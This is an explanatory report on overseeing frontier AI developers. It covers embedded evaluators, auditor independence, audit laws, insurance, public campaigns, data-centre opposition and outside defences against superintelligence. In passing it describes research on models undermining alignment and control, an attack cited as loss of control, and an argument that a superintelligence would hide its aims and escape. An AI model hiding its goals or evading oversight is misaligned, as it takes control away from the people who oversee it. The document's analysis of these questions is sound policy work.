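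Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, to the supervisors that governments place in large banks. *Who Can Say No?* objects that bank supervisors have three things the evaluators lack. The state or a levy funds the supervisors, so a bank can't cut off their pay when it dislikes their findings. They can escalate a concern in known steps, from a question to a warning to an order. They can also freeze a product, block a dividend or take away the bank's licence.

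The paper therefore proposes a supervisor inside each laboratory who could halt very large training runs, the release of very capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a secure test environment. Participating laboratories would pay for this through a common fund. The supervisor's power would come from a contract at first and later from law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks had a similar system in which their clearing house examined members and expelled those that failed.

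The paper gives a sensible account of what evaluators lack, but its measures are only proposals. It is a preprint, nobody has tested the measures on a frontier laboratory, and the paper acknowledges that the theories it cites don't establish that the measures would work. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The contract is also weak because a laboratory could withdraw from it when the supervisor's order would most harm its interests.

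Even a supervisor with legal powers may not use them in time. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Regulators were able to deal with the aftermath of that collapse, but they might not be able to do so if a superintelligence escaped.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

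In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They did not specify who would evaluate their companies or what the evaluators could publish.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as an independent evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text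 of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators get less access, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

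OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align and control them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo's team can speak to and may withhold information for several reasons.

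| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and data; staff whom OpenAI has approved | A few models, including at least one unreleased; selected tests and records |
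| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Public reports; Apollo can explain the limits on its work | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on unreleased models |
| Power to stop training or release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when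 nobody was forcing it to, but fears that it is retreating from the stronger pledge.

Two METR reports from November show that outside checks can provide independent evidence about a developer. For an earlier project, separate from the embedded evaluators, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders had little other independent evidence on this, and the report led to calls for new regulation.

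However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a fair reason for secrecy if racing is dangerous. The secrecy also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

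The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seems to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

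METR published this review nearly four months after 15 July, and Anthropic had finished training two more models by then. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that laboratories publish how long each generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it, so that people can see when checking falls behind, as it did in this case. Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next model. METR's findings may have contributed to that decision, but METR had no power to order a delay.

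### Who chooses the auditors?

Critics complain that developers dominate the standards committees and pick their own auditors. There is good evidence for both complaints.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that about 55% of the members of the European standards committee for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. It also reported that developers had special workshops with the chairs of the code of practice, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and brief questions. Developers need to be involved because they know things about frontier models that nobody else does, but they don't need to be the majority. Meta didn't sign the code, so developers probably didn't get everything they wanted from it.

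Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may soften their criticism without being asked. METR and Redwood Research admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators again had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. Auditors have even more reason to soften criticism when the company pays them. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed.

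An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who picks and pays auditors can make audits much more reliable. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report assigning auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paying them from a central fund, and having other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. At the remaining factories, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

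The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than a measurement of deception by an AI model. But a common fund and random assignment would be cheap for AI companies, and Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding.

Random assignment requires many more competent evaluators than exist now. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that METR's staff will have to leave a lot unread.

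Evaluators have started to set their own terms. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter demanding control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If all competent evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer couldn't hire a competent one on weaker terms. A customer or a court could also ask why a developer had refused terms that its rivals accepted.

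### The new audit laws

State laws could make some of these terms compulsory. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to enrol with the state and gives people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. California's SB 813 has the state approve private organisations to verify AI systems. An early version would have given developers that passed such a check a defence against some lawsuits, which would have created equally strong incentives to take part and to find a lenient verifier. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to submit to independent audits.

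These laws make it harder for a company to avoid auditors or use a dishonest one. They have less effect on what the audit checks. If an auditor only compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass easily.

The auditors still only check developers and don't stop them, but their reports can help people with more power. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Regular audits would give a prosecutor this kind of evidence earlier, perhaps before an attack.

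Developers are also trying to influence any federal law that would override these state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz found a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic stronger than a rival bill in some ways, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Amodei defended the company's record by listing positions that had cost it money, including its support for an earlier California safety law.

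Few other governments are ready to take over the checking. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had made more progress on setting up institutions than on testing, verification and accountability. Shared standards would help these countries most, since they could adopt methods they don't have the staff to develop.

### What insurers can and can't do

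Insurers can charge careless companies more before anything goes wrong. Suppose a company that uses AI agents has a 2% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim. The expected claim is $10 million a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. If a monitoring system halved the chance, the insurer could cut the annual premium by about $5 million, so the company would save money if the system cost less than that per year.

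An insurer might also exclude losses from AI agents that act without a person's approval. A hospital using such agents would then have to keep a person in charge, carry the risk itself, or get the developer to accept it by contract. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. A complete exclusion can make customers more cautious, but it gives them no guidance on which precautions would be enough.

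Insurers can only reward a precaution if they know it works. They have more than a century of records on fires and boilers, but hardly any on autonomous agents. They also rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model and suffer from the same flaw on the same day.

Frontier developers have less reason than their customers to care about insurance premiums. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for newer AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even if the premium were $30 million, a tenth of the higher figure, a discount would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on computing.

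Insurance can't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or to pay. It would also fail in a catastrophe that cost $10 trillion, which would bankrupt the world's reinsurers (which insure other insurers), because they have less than $1 trillion of capital between them. Insurers, like developers facing lawsuits, have no financial reason to count damage beyond what they could pay, so premiums can't reflect the catastrophic risk that matters most here.

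The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests a partial solution: after a smaller accident, courts could add damages for the larger catastrophe that the developer risked. If the developer had taken a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion disaster, the extra damages would be $10 billion. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that nobody could pay for, but only if a smaller accident comes first and somebody can estimate the chance of the larger one.

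Mengesha proposes a bond that a developer would lose if the warning signs in its advance plan appeared and it failed to act, even if no accident followed. An independent panel would set the scenarios and the auditing rules, and its members would rotate, which should make it harder for companies to capture. The bond would have to be enormous to deter a company that thought it was about to win the race. Someone would also have to decide when a warning sign had appeared. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether a threshold Anthropic chose itself had been reached, and Anthropic would have had much more reason to argue if billions of dollars had been at stake.

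## What can campaigns, local communities and the public do?

A bond big enough to deter a frontier developer would need a law behind it, and legislators rarely impose such costs on a rich industry unless voters want them to. Campaigners and local communities can affect what legislators and developers do in four main ways:

- They can put an issue on the agenda, so that officials have to respond to it.
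- They can make a position costly at elections.
- They can withhold something developers need, such as land, electricity, customers or a good reputation.
- They can change what people regard as acceptable, so that companies and governments avoid some actions even when no law forbids them.

The first, second and last of these change the risk only if somebody else acts. A march outside OpenAI's offices doesn't itself stop a training run, but a senator or engineer who sees it might later help to stop one.

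### The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

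The letter probably had more effect on governments. By the end of 2023 Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and President Biden had ordered developers to report on very large training runs. But governments would probably have taken up the subject anyway, perhaps a little later. ChatGPT had become famous months before the letter, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

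The Institute tried again in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. A politician of almost any party could therefore support the ban without siding with political opponents.

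The second condition would give the public a veto, although the signatories didn't specify how to measure buy-in. In a poll of about 2,000 US adults commissioned by the Institute, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% probably overstates support for a ban, because few people will tell a pollster they want something built before anyone knows it is safe.

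In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban superintelligence, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. Neither bill has become law.

Campaigners can also use the industry's own statements. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that after Alexandr Wang announced that superintelligence was arriving, a congresswoman asked how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated them.

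### Marches and blockades

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, holds protests for a global halt to training the most powerful systems. Stop AI, an American group, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of its members.

These movements are still small. More than 300 people marched through London in February 2026, and hundreds marched again in November, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. In the same month about 100 people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters to demand that Trump and Xi agree to ban superintelligence. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports that the organisers announced rallies in about 20 cities.

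Larger protests can change votes. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared American counties where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the first big Tea Party rallies, with similar counties where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but had no other obvious connection with politics. Each additional protester brought the Republicans roughly 7 to 14 extra votes in the 2010 elections. But the rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, who had a major party to vote for, so a few hundred marchers in London can't expect a similar effect.

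Disruptive protest may help more moderate groups. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The researchers had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, so something else may explain the small rise.

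Violence would probably harm the cause. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone who had been associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

In the US elections of November 2026, two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, backed opposite positions on AI. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent over $63 million.

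Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. This is weak evidence that Leading the Future's money worked better, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change of tactics to a backlash from voters in both parties.

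The networks had been much bolder in the primaries, spending $21.3 million on a single contest in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. However, NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against him that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation.

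Campaign spending didn't always win a candidate's agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Voters may have influenced politicians more than the donors did. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) names winning candidates in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin who campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. However, midterm voters usually punish the president's party, so some of these candidates might have won anyway.

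Congress may not pass a federal law on AI even if a large majority of voters want one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. Public First, the best-financed campaign for stricter rules, also depends partly on funding from a frontier developer, whose interests won't always match the public's.

### How many data centres have residents stopped?

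Residents have had quicker results against data centres, because a local council can often refuse a permit without waiting for Congress. Protesters held 142 demonstrations in 42 states on one weekend in July 2026, according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In November, voters approved a ban or pause in 38 of 41 local ballot measures, by an early Ballotpedia count cited in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026).

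Estimates of how much data center construction grassroots groups have stopped vary widely. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, includes delayed projects and calls the first quarter of 2026 a record. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) gives the totals for that quarter. *America’s data-centre backlash puts the AI boom at risk*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, counts only cancellations and reaches a third of that value.

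Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a third-quarter figure twice that of the research firm Relae, which McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double*.

| Quarter of 2026 | What the figure covers | Projects | Planned investment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Stan |
| First | Cancelled | At least 20 | $42 billion | Hindustan Times |
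| Second | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Third | Cancelled | No figure | About $130 billion | Heatmap News |
| Third | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven by formal denial and four by zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap News estimates that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. It considers its total of $260 billion for the first nine months an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

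Even so, the industry keeps growing. The largest technology companies expected to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports an estimate that, despite more than 300 local moratoriums, the US industry may add over 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Nearly half of that capacity was already at an advanced stage of construction.

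Some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections among the industry's other problems. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that investors had turned against AI before the election because of weak revenue. They cite a forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. Crediting residents with the full value of every project they opposed therefore overstates their influence.

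### Are residents trying to stop superintelligence?

People who oppose data centres mostly do so for reasons other than the risk from superintelligence. ITPro's *‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’* attributes much of the opposition to concerns about electricity and the environment, and residents also complain about noise and the loss of farmland.

Local nuisance can't explain all of the opposition to data centres. In an April survey by the Pew Research Center, Americans who had only heard of data centres were as opposed to them as those living within five miles of one. Hindustan Times describes residents who begged councils to reject projects because they hoped to slow AI.

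The motive matters because a developer can answer complaints about electricity bills without slowing down. Ohio makes operators above a certain size pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Under OpenAI's new terms, developers pay for grid upgrades and sign no secret deals with local officials, as Kump notes. These measures help residents but don't address the fear of losing control of a superintelligence. One federal proposal would combine the two causes by stopping the construction of AI data centres until the law requires AI to be safe.

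Blocking a data centre may also have little effect on the training of frontier models. According to Hindustan Times, American data centres had just under 12 gigawatts of capacity, and developers used perhaps 1 to 2 gigawatts to train frontier models. Most of the rest was available for serving customers. A company short of capacity could keep training by turning customers away, although it needs their money to pay for the next model.

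Future training runs will be easier to obstruct if they need much larger sites. Anthropic has estimated that training a single frontier model could take up to 5 gigawatts of power by 2028. Few places can supply that much, so a handful of local refusals might matter a lot.

A rough calculation shows how much residents would have to stop. Suppose opposition deprived developers of 10% of their computing power. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, developers would make up the loss in about five weeks:

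ln(1/0.9) / ln(3) ≈ 0.096 years

To cause a one-year delay, opponents would have to remove two-thirds of the computing power. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need chips to find better algorithms. But cancelling a tenth of the industry's projects would probably provide much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

### Does construction simply move?

Some data centre construction moves elsewhere when a community opposes it. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. The federal government approved the project on public land nearby in June, and the developer withdrew its application to the city in July. West Virginia exempts certified data centres from local zoning and noise rules. Kump concludes that construction is moving to places where residents can't refuse it, or where they badly need the money.

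Moving a data centre project elsewhere is harder if whole states refuse it. Huff (2026) reports in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* that Diode Ventures cancelled a project in East Texas because Governor Greg Abbott had become stricter about rural data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who takes over from Abbott in January, has promised to stop approvals until the legislature passes protections. One firm estimates that about 40% of planned US data centre capacity is in states whose newly elected governors have promised to stop or pause construction.

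If local communities refused data centres, developers could still build abroad, as many did in Malaysia when Singapore stopped approving them. This might increase the danger if the new host had weaker safety laws or refused inspectors. Local refusals would therefore reduce the risk from superintelligence more if an international agreement also covered the alternative sites.

If customers boycott one developer, most will probably switch to another. A boycott can reward a more careful competitor, but it won't slow the whole industry unless people also use less AI.

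### Religious teaching and what people find acceptable

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). He could influence developers indirectly, through the Catholic Church's roughly 1.4 billion members, who include legislators, investors and AI engineers. If they come to think that building an uncontrollable machine is wrong, developers may find it harder to recruit staff and win contracts.

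It is too early to know whether the encyclical will have this effect, but an earlier religious statement appears to have changed opinion. In 1983 the US Catholic bishops called for a halt to new nuclear weapons. The sociologist Andrew Greeley reported that the share of American Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose from about a third to more than half within a year, while Protestant opinion barely changed. The increase doesn't seem to have lasted. Bishops and priests would probably have to keep speaking about AI for years to change what Catholics consider acceptable.

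### The nuclear freeze and the landmine ban

The bishops' letter supported the nuclear freeze movement, one of the largest protest movements in American history. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that November voters supported a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states when he was re-elected in 1984.

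Even so, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that they pushed Reagan into negotiations and influenced Gorbachev. Beth Fischer gives Reagan more credit in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), arguing that he changed course by early 1984, after a NATO exercise that Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending.

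Anti-nuclear protesters probably made it politically easier for Reagan to negotiate, but they also needed a Soviet leader who was willing to agree. People campaigning against superintelligence likewise need both Trump and Xi, or their successors, to agree. American voters can put pressure on only their own president, and Chinese citizens have much less freedom to campaign.

The campaign against landmines got the treaty it wanted. Six organisations founded the campaign in 1992, and in 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the usual UN forum, where any country could block agreement. By the end of 1997, 122 states had signed. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price credits campaigners with putting mines on the agenda and making it shameful to use them. The Red Cross and sympathetic governments helped, as did the end of the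 Cold War. Mines also had limited military value, so most states gave up little by signing.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ban still had some influence on the United States, which has hardly used these mines since 1991. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion.

A ban on superintelligence would be harder to win in the same way. The ban on mines saved many people even without the great powers, because each country that stopped using mines made its own battlefields safer. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave most frontier developers free to continue. Governments also expect much greater military and economic benefits from AI than they got from mines.

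### Is public concern too shallow, or aimed at the wrong thing?

Even if most people dislike AI, they may not do much about it. Shortly before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cited polls in which voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. The exit poll suggests otherwise, but it combined AI with data centres, and people tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly.

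Opposition to local construction has grown. A poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research in August 2026 found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A year earlier, they had been roughly evenly split. Opinion that changes this fast could change back, for instance if electricity bills fell or a recession made data centre jobs more attractive. Campaigners therefore have good reason to push for legislation while public concern is high.

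Public concern can influence politicians even when it is shallow, if few voters feel strongly on the other side. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending.

Campaigns also risk making AI safety a partisan cause. Democrats ran against the technology industry in 2026, while Trump, Tom's Hardware reports, said that communities opposing data centres want to be "backwards and poor". If Republican voters come to see caution about AI as a Democratic position, a treaty or federal law will be harder to pass. So far, opposition to data centres crosses party lines. The founder of Conserve Ohio, a local campaign group, told Heatmap that at least 65% of its volunteers were longtime Republicans. Campaigners can help to keep the cause bipartisan by working with politicians from both parties, just as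 the organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence recruited signatories from both.

Critics of the 2023 pause letter, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, complained that dramatic talk of future AI drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Across three experiments, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read about AI causing human extinction, others about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

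In an experiment, headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, although an experiment with headlines can't show how legislators divide their time or charities divide their money.

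The data-centre campaigns suggest that officials who respond to complaints about water and electricity may think they have dealt with the public's objections to AI, even if developers can still train whatever models they like. This may be a serious problem for anyone worried about superintelligence.

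## Can people outside the laboratories limit the harm once a dangerous system exists?

If laws, treaties and campaigns fail to stop a developer from building a dangerous system, some people think that hospitals, banks, software companies and ordinary users could still limit the harm. If they are right, thousands of organisations can reduce the risk. Others think a superintelligence would get past any defence, which would leave nearly all the influence with the people who decide whether to build it.

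### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the optimistic case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity or the internet. AI may transform society, but they expect this to take decades, and they think people can stay in control of AI without a technical breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that inventing a method takes far less time than putting it to use. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and working methods to suit it. Both expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, so people would find many of its faults before relying on it heavily.

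They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, because in their view intelligence isn't a single scale on which AI could rise far above people. They think the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change the world. People became powerful mostly through tools and institutions, and AI can be another of their tools. A system that out-thinks any individual might still be weaker than people who use AI.

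Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which is the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They would put many defences close to where the harm happens. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can see the same message going to a million people. They oppose confining AI to a few companies, because one failure could then affect everybody.

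This account fits hospitals and factories well but frontier developers much less well, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory as soon as training ends, or let it act on computer systems during training. Adopting AI slowly does not protect a hospital from a system that escapes from another organization's test.

### Technology that favours defenders

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, especially ones that don't need a central authority to run them. Better ventilation, for example, removes a virus from the air whoever released it. Programmers can also prove mathematically that software lacks certain kinds of flaw, which protects it against both human and AI attackers.

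Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralised defence, doesn't rely on it alone. In January 2025 he suggested that the world might need a way to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Doing that would take something close to a global authority.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues proposed a broader plan in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that restrictions on models weaken as training gets cheaper, so society also has to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend itself against those it can't avoid, and repair the damage afterwards. For attacks on a power grid, this might mean prosecuting people who attempt them, fixing flaws in the grid's software, and keeping backup generators at hospitals.

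### Who supplies safety?

Michael Nielsen, a scientist known for his work on quantum computing, has a similar view of where safety comes from. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares AI to fire. People reduced the danger of fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, rather than by trying to make matches that can't burn down a house. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

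Companies provide some kinds of safety without much prompting. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years, partly because a crash is obvious and costs the industry a lot of money. Markets do much worse when harm is slow, hard to see or borne by third parties, as it was with asbestos. Nielsen expects many of the harms from superintelligence to be like this, so other institutions would have to deal with them.

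Companies that make synthetic DNA are neither frontier developers nor governments, yet they can stop a criminal whom an AI system has helped. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a consortium whose members make roughly 80% of synthetic DNA and already screen orders voluntarily. They check customers and compare the ordered sequences with those of known pathogens, and they refuse suspicious orders and report them to the police. But Nielsen considers the screening rudimentary, and companies outside the consortium make the remaining 20%.

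People at leading AI companies have told Nielsen that all the important safety work happens inside those companies or with their partners. He thinks they are sincere but wrong, because a system's safety depends on the world around it. One developer's safeguards also don't restrict what others do. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

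Nielsen makes a stronger case that outsiders are necessary than that they will succeed. He accepts that safety is slower and more expensive to provide outside the system than inside it. He also fears that AI could speed up the discovery of technologies like Bostrom's black balls, and that the only defence against some of them may be not to develop them.

### Would any defence work against a superintelligence?

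Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think outside defence is hopeless. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would find methods of attack that nobody has thought of.
2. It would expect people to resist, so it would hide its aims until it could win.
3. It would need only one method that worked, while defenders would have to block them all.
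4. People can prepare only for attacks they can imagine, so their defences would fail.

The first step has some historical support. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Nielsen explains that they had wrongly assumed one of its ingredients would be inert. If outstanding scientists can miss something like that in their own bomb, a much better scientist could probably find dangerous things that everyone else has missed.

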